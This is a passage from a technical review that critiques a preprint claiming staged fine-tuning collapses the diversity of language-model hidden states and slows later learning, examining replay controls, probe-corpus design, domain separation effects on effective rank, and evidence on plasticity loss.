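Variation between random seeds could easily hide a difference between 90 and 100, and the preprint's core runs use only three seeds. Raising replay to 50% would lower the expected dilution score to 50 and make the arms easier to tell apart. It would also reduce target learning, so researchers need to report each arm's target score alongside its effective rank. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) makes a similar point, that a model forgets less when fine-tuning changes its weights less, but may also learn less of the new skill. It would be useful to save several checkpoints from each arm and test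 whether replay preserves more diversity at the same target score.

### Overlap with the probe corpus

Replay can also raise effective rank by training the model on the kind of text in the probe corpus. Suppose a stage replays legal text and a sixth of the probe corpus is legal. The replay may help the model distinguish one contract from another and so spread out the hidden states for those texts. Measured diversity would rise, but the model's representations might have become more diverse only for legal text.

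This is a serious risk in the preprint's design. Its probe corpus covers general instructions, mathematics, code, safety, long reasoning and factual text. The first five are also among its six training pools, so a domain picked at random from those pools would have a five in six chance of being in the probe corpus.

The simplest precaution is to replay only domains that the probe corpus doesn't contain. A more informative design uses two replay runs, one with legal text and one with medical text, and tests each on both kinds of text. If legal replay raises diversity only on legal text and medical replay only on medical text, the metric reflects the replayed material. If each raises diversity on both, the benefit is more general. The replayed domain should also be separate from the later task used to measure plasticity, because otherwise replay gives the model early practice on that task.

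### Comparisons of related and unrelated replay

Kotha and Liang come closest to a direct comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a limited set of web-navigation demonstrations and reached 32.86% accuracy without replay. Replaying general instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than replaying demonstrations from another web-navigation task did, even though the general data was further from the target.

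However, Kotha and Liang chose general data that resembled the model's previous training stage. Data can be related to the new task or to the old ones, and their result supports replaying data close to the old ones. Replaying data from a domain far from both might not help. They also measured how well the model learned the target, so the result can't show whether either kind of replay preserves diversity.

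Kotha and Liang's smaller experiments suggest why the content of the replayed text might sometimes matter little. With 4 million target tokens in every run, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much target data to match the best replay run, depending on the domain. They suggest that replay slightly reduces a brief instability at the start of fine-tuning and stops the model from overfitting a small sample. Neither effect obviously requires the model to rehearse a particular skill. If instability or overfitting also narrows hidden states, replaying unrelated text might help prevent that too.

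*Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) tested more extreme material, mixing random word sequences or general text into fine-tuning to protect a model's memory of facts. Its theoretical argument predicts that while the model is first learning the facts, mixing should help most if the added data is unrelated to both the facts and the later training. During the later training, data resembling the original facts should help more. Replay in a chain of post-training stages usually happens during this later training, so related data may work better there, at least for preserving memory.

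### Lost performance and lost knowledge

Replay can restore performance without restoring knowledge, because the knowledge may never have been lost. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented people to control exactly what the model had learned. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then trained it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0). In Task 1, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

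Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of Task 1. To test whether the model had forgotten the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not have taught the tested answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% at the end of Task 1. The model had kept most of the facts and lost only the ability to use them in answering, which Zheng and colleagues call task alignment.

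| Method during Task 1 | Final accuracy on Task 0 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 11% |
| Lower layers frozen | 44% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 77% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 81% |

The replay results support the same conclusion. With 20% replay, overall accuracy was 77%. If replay had protected only the replayed questions and left the rest at 11%, accuracy would have been about 29%, assuming the test covered all the questions evenly. Replay must therefore also have kept unreplayed answers accessible.

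At least some of the performance loss can be prevented without replay. Freezing the lower layers used no old data and achieved half of the gain from 20% replay. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, found that forgetting in BERT fell markedly once more than about 95% of its parameters were frozen. Most of the preprint's runs use LoRA, which freezes the original weights, so replay may have less forgetting to prevent in those runs.

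Training on unrelated tasks can also restore performance. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight varied tasks in sequence, accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then recovered during training on later ones. But their controlled experiment replayed only old data from Task 0, so it didn't test replaying unrelated data.

The same distinction could apply to collapse. If a little unrelated training reverses a fall in effective rank, the fall is more likely to be a temporary rearrangement than a lasting loss. The partial recovery after the preprint's refresh stage might be an example, though that stage used general instruction data. However, effective rank has no equivalent of the untaught half of the questions. Extra training might create new directions of variation without recovering the old ones, and effective rank would rise either way. A researcher would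 need to check how much of the recovered variance lies along the base model's original directions.

For hidden states, Zheng and colleagues measured only how far the largest direction of variation moved, not effective rank or any other count of directions. This direction shifted noticeably between steps 100 and 150 of Task 1 and again later, but the shifts cancelled, so it was almost the same at the end of the task as at the beginning.

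### A random-text control for prompts

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) separates the effect of the amount of text in a prompt from the effect of its content. It examines few-shot prompts, which give a model several worked examples before the question and sometimes make its answers worse. A possible explanation is that the examples distort the model's hidden states, in which case models whose hidden states move further should benefit less from the examples. But the few-shot prompts were also five to eight times longer than the prompts without examples, and length alone can move the hidden states.

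Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured how far the hidden states still moved. Random text accounted for 79% of the movement in Llama 3.3 70B but 14% in Granite 8B. Across ten models on a news task, the remainder, which he attributed to content, correlated positively with the benefit from examples (rank correlation +.65, $p=.043$). The distortion theory predicted a negative correlation.

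The control changed the result less than this suggests. Ovcharov reports a correlation of +.20 for total movement, but that seems to be an ordinary correlation, and the rank correlation calculated from his published table is about +.41. The data therefore contradicted the expected direction even before he subtracted the effect of length. Ten models is also a small sample, and leaving out Granite lowers the correlation from +.65 to +.50. Random text differs from real examples in grammar and predictability as well as meaning, so the subtraction may remove more than the effect of length.

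The experiment studied prompts and changed no weights. Replaying random tokens during fine-tuning would teach the model to predict nonsense, which could alter its hidden states in ways that a random prompt does not. A training study with a random-token arm would therefore still need an arm with ordinary text from an unrelated domain.

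## Measuring on target-domain text only

The last of the four checks changes only the probe corpus, so unlike replay, it needs no further training. After a mathematics stage, the researcher measures effective rank or the participation ratio on mathematics texts alone, in both the base and fine-tuned models. Comparing the drop on these texts with the drop on a fixed corpus of mixed domains helps show whether the loss is general. Liu and colleagues divide their fixed corpus equally among six types of text and label each text by domain, so they could compute the target-domain result from about 2,000 texts they have already run.

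### Four kinds of probe corpus

| Probe corpus | Strength | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix of domains | Same tokens at every checkpoint | Moving the domains apart can lower the count, and a change in one domain may hardly show |
| Target-domain text | Sensitive to changes in the domain just trained | The target changes from stage to stage, and other domains are missing |
| General text, such as Wikipedia | Shows side effects outside the target | May miss changes in other specialised domains |
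| Text the model generates | Reflects the model's behaviour in use | Tokens differ between checkpoints |

When a model is fine-tuned in several stages, the target domain changes from one stage to the next. If the researcher measures on mathematics texts after the mathematics stage and on programs after the code stage, the two counts differ partly because mathematics and code differ. It's better to measure every domain at every checkpoint and compare checkpoints only on the same domain.

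Generated text is harder to correct for. *Less is More* (Ruppik et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which machine-written text had a lower intrinsic dimension than human-written text. Replacing human reference answers with generated ones could therefore lower the count even if the model had not changed. To check for this, the researcher can save answers from the base and fine-tuned models, then run each set through both models. If the fine-tuned model's answers give a lower count than the base model's answers in both models, the text is responsible. If both sets give a lower count in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, the model has changed.

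The preprint's figure comparing these four kinds of corpus doesn't establish whether collapse was a measurement artefact, because neither its caption nor the text gives any values or a conclusion.

### Why the corpora can disagree

A mixed corpus contains two kinds of variance, because hidden states vary within each domain and the domains also have different averages. Suppose that a share $w_g$ of the hidden states comes from domain $g$, which has mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$, and that the mean of the whole corpus is $\mu$. For a hidden state in that domain,

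$$h_i-\mu=(h_i-\mu_g)+(\mu_g-\mu).$$

Multiply each side by its own transpose and average over the corpus. The cross terms disappear because deviations from a domain's own mean sum to zero, which leaves

$$\Sigma=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g\Sigma_g}_{\text{within domains}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\mu_g-\mu)(\mu_g-\mu)^\top}_{\text{between domains}}.$$

(This is exact if every covariance divides by the number of hidden states. Dividing by one less makes a negligible difference in a large sample.)

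With $G$ domains, the between-domain part has at most $G-1$ directions, because the weighted deviations $w_g(\mu_g-\mu)$ sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the same limit to 28 emotion labels, whose centred averages span at most 27 directions. For the preprint's six types of text, the limit is five.

When fine-tuning moves the domains apart, all of the added variance therefore goes into a handful of directions. Take six equally common domains that each have a variance of 1 in the same 100 directions, and let their means move apart evenly:

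| Variance added in each of five directions | Distance between any two domain means | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 95.9 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 17.4 | 40.4 |

The distances are in within-domain standard deviations. In the last row, 95 directions have a variance of 1 and five have a variance of 21, so the participation ratio is $200^2/(95+5\times 21^2)=17.4$. (If the five directions were new ones outside the original 100, the ratio would be 19.0.) A researcher using only the mixed corpus would report a severe collapse, even though each domain on its own still has a participation ratio of 100 and the domains are now far easier to tell apart.

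The participation ratio falls this much only when the separation is large. At 3.5 standard deviations, a linear classifier would already tell most of the texts apart, but the participation ratio has barely changed.

This could explain the preprint's reported fall in effective rank from .74 to .58. If these values are fractions of 1,536 dimensions, .74 corresponds to about 1,137 directions of equal variance. Giving five between-domain directions about 11% of the total variance, and leaving the rest equal, would lower the effective rank to .58. Real spectra are far from equal, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. Liu and colleagues measure the ratio of between-domain to within-domain covariance and write that mathematics and code tuning preserve or improve domain separability in some layers, but their tables do not include the ratio.

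Subtracting each domain's own mean from its hidden states before computing the participation ratio corrects this. In the toy example, it restores the ratio to 100 in every row. Computing the ratio separately for each domain also helps, because the average of several covariances can have more directions than any one of them. For example, if six domains each use 50 directions of their own, the average covariance has 300. If training then makes them all use the same 50, the average drops to 50 even though each domain still uses 50.

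Schaeffer and colleagues compute the ratio within groups, between groups and for everything pooled. They note that the pooled ratio is not generally the sum of the other two. In the last row of the table, the ratio is 100 within groups, 5 between groups and 17.4 pooled.

The split between the two kinds of variance also depends on the texts. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups hidden states by the next token, and groups those tokens into categories. The share of variance between categories had no consistent relationship with model size in Pythia, GPT-2 or Qwen2.5. The paper proposes that the split instead follows the information structure of the corpus. If so, a between-domain share measured on one corpus is a poor baseline for a share measured on another.

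Using a target-domain corpus doesn't fully remove the problem, because one domain can also contain groups. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning increased the distances between examples with different labels while largely preserving the examples' original arrangement. If a target corpus has two equally common labels and training adds a variance of 20 along the line between their means, a participation ratio of 100 falls to about 27. Researchers who see a fall on target text should check whether it remains after subtracting each label's mean.

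### Reading the four outcomes

If diversity falls on both the target-domain corpus and the mixed one, the loss may be general. In the most useful published comparison, *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-0.6B for an unusual target, forecasting numerical time series. They measured effective rank on 10,000 stretches of time-series data and 10,000 Wikipedia passages, leaving out the first position to avoid the attention sink. Averaged over the 28 layers, effective rank fell from about 50 to 27 on time series and from about 165 to 25 on Wikipedia, where the model's predictions also got worse.

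Measuring only on the target domain would have shown a 46% loss of effective rank, compared with about 85% on ordinary text. The gap may usually be smaller, because forecasting numbers is much further from pretraining than tuning on mathematics or code is. The layer average also hid some variation, since on time series effective rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones.

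If the count falls only on the mixed corpus, the domains may have moved apart or begun to share directions, as in the examples above, or a domain other than the target may have narrowed. Separate counts for each domain, plus a count on the mixed corpus after subtracting the domain means, should distinguish these causes.

Even a real drop in effective rank on a mixed corpus may not be caused by narrow training content. Wang trained one copy of Qwen3-0.6B on a broad collection of instructions and another on only the collection's closed question-answering examples, then measured both on 256 held-out texts from the whole collection. Effective rank at the last layer fell from about 192 to 174.8 with the broad content and to 179.4 with the narrow content, so the narrow content lowered it slightly less. Wang did not measure the question-answering texts separately, and the order might have been different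 on those.

A fall on the target corpus alone is what one would expect from specialisation. Ruppik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues, and measured its hidden states on held-out MultiWOZ dialogues, Reddit comments and Wikipedia. They used local intrinsic dimension, which depends on the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points around it fill $d$ dimensions evenly, then

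$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>x\right)=x^{-d},\qquad x\ge 1,$$

so the two distances are nearly equal when $d$ is large. Estimating $d$ in a small neighbourhood around each token and averaging gives the final value.

Training on MultiWOZ lowered the local dimension on MultiWOZ by 1.19 standard deviations. The differences on Reddit and Wikipedia were 0.08 and 0.1. Training on Reddit instead changed the dimension markedly on Reddit and hardly at all on MultiWOZ. Separation between domains can't explain this result, because moving two distant domains further apart would not change which points are neighbours. But a thin sheet can have a low local dimension and still bend through many directions, so effective rank on the same texts might not have fallen.

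An earlier paper that did not count dimensions, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), similarly reports that fine-tuning changed BERT's representations much more on target-task text than on Wikipedia sentences.

This kind of specialisation may be useful. A model that tracks what a customer wants to book can ignore many distinctions that matter elsewhere, which lowers the diversity of its representations on booking dialogues. In Ruppik and colleagues' experiments, performance usually improved when local dimension fell. When small models learned modular addition, the dimension dropped in the runs that went on to solve unseen problems and stayed mostly flat in those that only memorised. In an emotion-recognition task, it fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. Whether such specialisation makes later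 learning harder is a separate question.

It's also risky to conclude from this outcome that the other domains are unharmed, because a mixed corpus can mask a large loss in one domain. If mathematics texts lose 80 of their 100 directions and five other domains keep all of theirs, the participation ratio falls from 100 to 20 on mathematics but only to 99.4 on the mixture. A loss in code or law could go unnoticed in the same way. Even a loss shared by all domains can be masked if the domains move closer together. Suppose the means start 7.7 standard deviations apart, as in the third row of the table, and training merges them while cutting every domain from 100 directions to 60. The participation ratio on the mixed corpus then rises slightly, from 56.8 to 60.

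If diversity does not fall on target-domain text, that is only weak evidence that the model is undamaged on other text. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes repairing a damaged model by training it to match an undamaged teacher. Training on text from one domain restored the match only for that kind of text. On other text, CKA similarity to the teacher was as low as 0.53, and it rose to 0.996 once the training included such text. A check confined to the training domain would have missed the remaining damage. CKA measures similarity to the teacher rather than diversity, but effective rank computed on the same narrow corpus would have the same limitation.

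That matters most for collapse in the 2020 sense, because measurements on target text alone cannot show whether the features remain useful for other tasks.

### Comparing parts of a text

Collapse might also be confined to part of each text, so Liu and colleagues measure prompts, early answers, late answers, reasoning and refusals separately. They write that safety tuning concentrates the hidden states late in the answer and that training on long reasoning mostly affects late tokens. They plot this comparison too, but don't give its values in the text.

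Other studies support the separation. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how post-training changes a model's judgement of whether a German text was written by a human or a machine. In two models with saved checkpoints from each stage, he copied hidden states from one checkpoint into another at chosen positions. From the middle layers onwards, the change in the answers transferred when he copied the states at positions after the text, but not when he copied the text's own states. In earlier layers, the text's own states contributed in one of the two models. A probe corpus of plain texts, with no question or answer following them, could therefore miss much of what post-training changed. The experiment concerned answers, though, so it doesn't show that diversity fell at the later positions.

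The answer may need to be divided into more than two parts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models' next-token predictions before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems. The average difference was largest near the start of the answer, shrank through the middle and rose modestly towards the end. Cutting each answer in half would therefore combine the end with part of the middle, where predictions changed less. The hidden states may not follow the same pattern as the predictions, but separate counts for the start, middle and end would take little extra work.

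Each part should be compared with the same part in the base model, not with the other parts. Refusals use similar wording and occur mainly in safety texts, so their hidden states will probably have a low effective rank before any fine-tuning. Pooling the five parts also brings back the earlier problem, because their means can move apart along up to four directions and lower the combined count.

Length and sample size should match across both corpora and between prompts and answers. A long answer supplies many more tokens than a short prompt, and tokens from one text resemble one another, so each comparison should use the same number of texts and the same number of tokens from each text. Dropping the first position, as Roger and colleagues did, keeps short texts from contributing a larger share of attention sinks. Small samples bias the participation ratio downwards, so 2,000 texts from one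 domain should be compared with only 2,000 from the full mixture.

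## Whether lower diversity predicts harder later learning

Even if the fall in diversity is real and the training content caused it, claim C (that the fall makes later learning harder) needs separate evidence. Liu and colleagues train each checkpoint on a new task and give a theoretical argument in three steps. A future task depends on some direction $v$ in the hidden states. If the hidden states vary little along $v$, the task takes more examples to learn. Collapse reduces the variance along many such directions, so future tasks take more examples to learn.

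### Small directions and the cost of learning

Some evidence suggests that small directions matter. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* kept only the ten largest directions of the hidden states and tested models on SciQ, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from .838 to .225 for Pythia-1B and from .970 to .155 for OLMo-2-7B, both no better than guessing among four options. Removing the largest directions instead had little effect. The models could already do this task, so the result concerns existing skills, but learning a new task could plausibly depend on small directions too. This is a problem for the participation ratio, which gives those directions the least weight.

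The cost of using a small direction is less certain. According to the preprint, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\sigma_v^2$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$. Suppose the label equals $a$ times a hidden state's position along $v$, plus noise with standard deviation $\tau$. An estimate of $a$ from $n$ examples then has a typical error of

$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma_v\sqrt n},$$

so keeping that error fixed does require $n$ to grow as $1/\sigma_v^2$. But if fine-tuning only squeezed the hidden states to half their former width along $v$, the correct $a$ would double. The classifier could tolerate twice the error and would need no extra examples. The preprint's rule applies if something discourages large weights, or if the hidden states contain noise that doesn't shrink along with the signal.

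There is better reason to expect lower diversity to make later learning harder when the number of training steps is fixed. When gradient descent fits a linear classifier using squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error along direction $i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The learning rate has to stay below $2/\lambda_1$, or the error along the direction with the largest eigenvalue will grow. With $\eta=1/\lambda_1$, cutting the error along the second direction to 1% of its initial value takes about 7 steps in the toy model with eigenvalues 2, 1, 1 and 0. It takes about 16 steps with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0, although the second direction has lost no variance.

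This mechanism requires only that the largest direction grow, and the preprint's derivation predicts that growth. However, developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. That can offset much of the slowdown when the large direction lies along a few individual dimensions, as massive activations do. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so the model can enlarge a direction it needs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but expect that enlarging a direction would interfere more with what the model already does.

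### The gap in the derivation

The weakest step is the claim that collapse reduces variance along the low-variance directions. Adding variance along the high-variance directions need not reduce it along the low-variance ones. The cross terms in the covariance formula could cause such a reduction if an update moved the hidden states against their existing variation, but the preprint doesn't argue that this happens.

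A possible reply is that normalisation layers make relative size matter. Suppose a model's hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, and fine-tuning pushes half of them ten units one way along the first direction and half ten units the other way. The variance along that direction rises to 101, and the average squared length of a hidden state doubles from 100 to 200. A layer that restores the old length then roughly halves the variance in the other 99 directions. Under the $1/\sigma_v^2$ rule, a task that depends on one of those directions would need about twice as many examples.

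The reply closes the gap, but it also shows that the participation ratio is a poor measure of how many more examples later learning needs. In this example the ratio falls from 100 to about 3.9, while the number of examples needed only doubles. If fine-tuning instead pushes every hidden state ten units in the same direction, normalisation again halves the variance in the other 99 directions and the number of examples needed still doubles, but the participation ratio stays close to 100 because subtracting the mean removes the shift. If the extra variance comes from massive activations at a few tokens, the ratio can collapse while normalisation leaves all the other tokens unchanged.

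The preprint predicts that collapse does the most harm to tasks whose directions have low variance after the earlier stages. To test this more directly, a researcher could train a linear classifier for the future task on the base model's hidden states, take the direction it uses as $v$, and track the normalised variance along $v$ at every checkpoint. If the argument is right, that variance should predict how hard the task is to learn better than effective rank does. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

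### Stage number and transfer

In the preprint's detailed results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, effective rank falls at each of the first four stages, so it is hard to separate from the number of stages. Across the base model and those four checkpoints, the future-task score correlates at .993 with effective rank and −.985 with stage number.

The refresh stage helps separate the effect of effective rank from that of stage number, because effective rank rises there while the stage number keeps growing. A straight line fitted to the first five checkpoints predicts a score of 65.0 after the refresh if it uses effective rank, and 59.0 if it uses the stage number. The actual score was 65.2. This supports effective rank over stage number as the better predictor, though the evidence comes from one checkpoint.

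However, it doesn't show that effective rank is the cause. The same calculation using the entropy of the model's predictions gives 64.8, which is nearly as close. The refresh is also further training on general instructions, which might help with the next task directly, regardless of its effect on the hidden states.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, show how much this kind of transfer can matter. They trained small language models by cycling many times through eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. At intervals they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of a ninth language, Vietnamese, and recorded how fast its loss fell. Copies made just after English consistently learned Vietnamese better than copies made after any other language, and copies made after Japanese did worse.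 These differences often hid the smaller effect of plasticity loss, so for finer measurements they tested only after Russian, Chinese and German, which transfer to Vietnamese about equally well.

Each checkpoint in the Qwen2.5-1.5B sequence comes after training on a different kind of data. The future-task score might be lowest after safety tuning because training on refusals helps little with the next task, and it might recover after the refresh because training on general instructions helps more. The score also appears to measure final performance rather than improvement. A checkpoint that had forgotten something useful could start lower and finish lower, even if it learned just as fast. Reporting the score before and after the future-task training would distinguish a lower starting point from slower learning.

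Liu and colleagues also report results for four models and four kinds of data. In every model, code has the lowest collapse index (an average of several of the preprint's metrics) and the highest future-task score, followed by mathematics, long reasoning and safety. Because the same four kinds of data appear each time, this is closer to one confirmation than four, and two unrelated orderings of four items agree by chance once in 24 times. It is also unclear whether the four labels refer to the data the model had been trained on or to the task it learned next. If they refer to the next task, safety might have the lowest score simply because that task is harder.

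The preprint describes a regression that could help with these problems. It predicts the future-task score from effective rank, anisotropy, similarity to earlier checkpoints, prediction entropy and adapter-update overlap, with baselines that vary by model family and stage sequence. It is meant to test whether these metrics predict anything beyond the current target score, validation loss and total training tokens. However, the listed predictors include none of these three, and the text gives no coefficients. The five predictors are also highly correlated in the Qwen2.5-1.5B results, so a regression on similar data could not easily separate their effects.

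Comparing stage orders, which the design already includes, would be more convincing. One sequence trains on general instructions, then mathematics, then code, and another swaps the last two. After three stages, both models have seen the same data in the same amounts. If the order that leaves a higher effective rank also leaves a higher future-task score, stage number can't explain the link. The models would still differ in what they saw last, so it would help to end both sequences with the same short stage. Liu and colleagues plot a comparison of stage orders, but their text doesn't give the values.

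### High counts in damaged models, low counts in good ones

Wang found that effective rank can rise while a model gets much worse. Wang fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps in four ways, with three random seeds for each, and measured the final models on one fixed set of held-out texts:

| Training | Held-out loss | Effective rank | Centred RankMe, compared with healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
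| Healthy (varied instructions) | 2.530 | 174.8 | – |
| Narrow domain | 2.586 | 179.4 | Higher |
| Learning rate 15 times higher, no warm-up | 3.153 | 183.2 | Lower |
| Eight examples repeated | 4.429 | 329.2 | Higher |

Repeating eight examples left the held-out loss 75% above that of the healthy runs, yet effective rank nearly doubled. Choosing a checkpoint by effective rank would therefore have selected the worst one. Variance had shifted away from the dominant direction, with the largest eigenvalue falling from 84.79 to 74.53 while the total variance rose from 649.6 to 820.3.

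The high learning rate also damaged the model, but in that condition the centred version of RankMe and the number of directions needed for 95% of the variance both fell. Effective rank rose slightly, but within the variation between seeds. Average cosine similarity was lower in all three of the other conditions than in the healthy runs, so anisotropy fell, whereas collapse would predict a rise. Wang concludes that the direction of change depends on both the kind of damage and the statistic.

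Wang used only one small model, and effective rank clearly rose under damage in only one of the conditions. Wang also measured the outcome by held-out loss, which can worsen even when a model learns something new well. In a further set of runs, Wang trained the model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Its loss on unseen GSM8K problems improved from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on the held-out instructions worsened from 2.58 to about 2.98. So the model that had memorised eight examples might still have been able to learn a new task. Its high effective rank shows that a high value doesn't reliably indicate general health, but leaves claim C open.

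Conversely, a network can perform well even when its measured diversity is very low. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tracked the hidden states of image-recognition networks through training. They measured stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. One convolutional network classified 90.35% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although it finished with a stable rank of 1.05 in its narrowest layer, which suggests almost complete collapse. A count based on the entropy of the singular values, as in RankMe, was still 10.4 in its narrowest layer. Averaged across layers, that count fell from about 166 after the first pass through the data, when accuracy was at chance, to 33 by the end of training.

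Stable rank ignores almost everything except the largest direction, and Gowda and Mittal don't mention subtracting the mean, so a large component shared by all images could account for much of the low figure. A high stable rank didn't guarantee success either, since all 18 plain convolutional networks whose stable rank stayed high failed to learn because their gradients had vanished. But extreme collapse did go with failure, as all 41 networks whose hidden states had shrunk to essentially one direction by both counts stayed at chance. These networks were learning their first task, so the results are weak evidence about whether a fall from, for example, 300 directions to 200 would slow down learning the next one.

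### Post-training methods that widen or narrow the hidden states

According to the preprint, each of the first four stages narrows the hidden states. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* found a different pattern in Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with three post-training stages. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning on instructions, rose again during preference optimisation, and fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

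The results may conflict because the studies used different texts. That study measured the last token of 15,000 web texts, whereas Liu and colleagues measure tokens throughout a corpus of prompts and answers. Wang, who also used instruction texts, likewise saw effective rank fall during ordinary instruction tuning. If the sign of the change depends on the texts, we need to specify which texts we used to measure diversity when we claim that it predicts later learning.

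The study came closest to testing claim C when it fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preferences. Checkpoints with more pretraining had a higher effective rank, and after fine-tuning they had a lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH text, as claim C would predict. But they had a higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a related dataset that they hadn't trained on. When a language model judged them against versions fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, their win rate dropped from 14% to 9% with more pretraining. A higher effective rank was therefore associated with better learning of the new data but poorer generalisation beyond it. Effective rank rose along with the amount of pretraining, so this comparison has much the same confound as the preprint's, but in the other direction.

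Reinforcement learning narrowed the model's hidden states and had mixed effects on its ability to solve mathematics competition problems. After 2,400 steps, the model was more likely than before to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256. The narrower model was evidently better at finding familiar solutions but worse at finding unusual ones. Neither result measures later learning. Measuring that would require fine-tuning both the original model and the reinforcement-trained model on the same new task. The paper describes its findings as "primarily correlational".

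### Experiments on plasticity itself

Some evidence for a link comes from *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), which trained small networks on a long series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels in a new order. It measured effective rank on 2,000 examples before each task, much as the preprint's design requires. Effective rank fell as the networks lost plasticity, but their weights also grew and more of their units went dead (stopped responding to inputs). The paper treats each of these three changes as a partial explanation for the loss of plasticity.

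The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a possible mechanism: an agent whose features occupy few directions may represent dissimilar situations similarly, which makes it harder to learn a different value for each. The survey also reports that rank is closely tied to the number of dead units, and that resetting inactive units raises rank. If learning improves after such a reset, the cause might be the extra directions or the revived units.

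*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) finds that its method for preserving plasticity keeps feature rank close to that of networks trained from scratch. The paper says only that this "may explain" the method's benefit. It also describes feature rank as a property of the weight matrices, so the result bears only indirectly on the diversity of hidden states.

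Other experiments count against a simple causal link. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tried to falsify several proposed explanations for plasticity loss, including the rank of a network's features. It constructed some learning problems in which feature rank correlated positively with plasticity and others in which it correlated negatively, depending on how the environment gave rewards. A correlation found in one set of tasks might therefore reverse in another.

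*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) changed the rank directly by adding a term to the training objective that rewards a high feature rank. The rank stayed high, but networks with the leaky-ReLU activation function still lost plasticity. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, rank and error both rose. This is close to the intervention that Liu and colleagues say would provide the strongest evidence, and it shows that a high rank isn't enough to keep a network plastic. A low rank might still do harm, and results from small image classifiers may not apply to large pretrained language models.

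The evidence that plasticity declines in language models is recent. Every model that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The smallest two declined from the first cycle of languages, while the 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. Three models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined, so the decline did not require abrupt changes of content. Weight size, inactive units and the spread of attention were each inconsistent indicators of the decline. In the 106-million-parameter model, for instance, average weight size shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after the decline had begun. Their main analysis did not count directions in the hidden states.

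If prolonged training reduces plasticity whatever its content, a study of claim C needs a comparison model with the same amount of extra training. But the decline seems to be slow. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate from their models to predict that a billion-parameter model would start losing plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, far more than a typical fine-tuning stage uses. The preprint's ten-point drop over four stages would then probably need another explanation, such as forgetting or poor transfer.

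*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival predictor, the strength of weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. The team pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. On the reasoning tasks, the best strength was 1.0 for models trained on the usual amount of data for their size and 0.3 for one trained on seven times as much. In four of the five groups of models, the best strength for these tasks was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. A model with lower pretraining loss could therefore perform worse after fine-tuning, which is another reason not to treat Wang's held-out loss as a measure of plasticity.

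Han and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay made the hidden states more linearly separable, so a linear classifier could more easily tell categories apart. Effective rank doesn't measure separability, and it can fall while a mixed corpus becomes easier to separate, as in the example of domains moving apart. Liu and colleagues already measure domain separability, so they could add it to their regression and test whether effective rank still predicts the future-task score.

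## Running the checks together and reading the results

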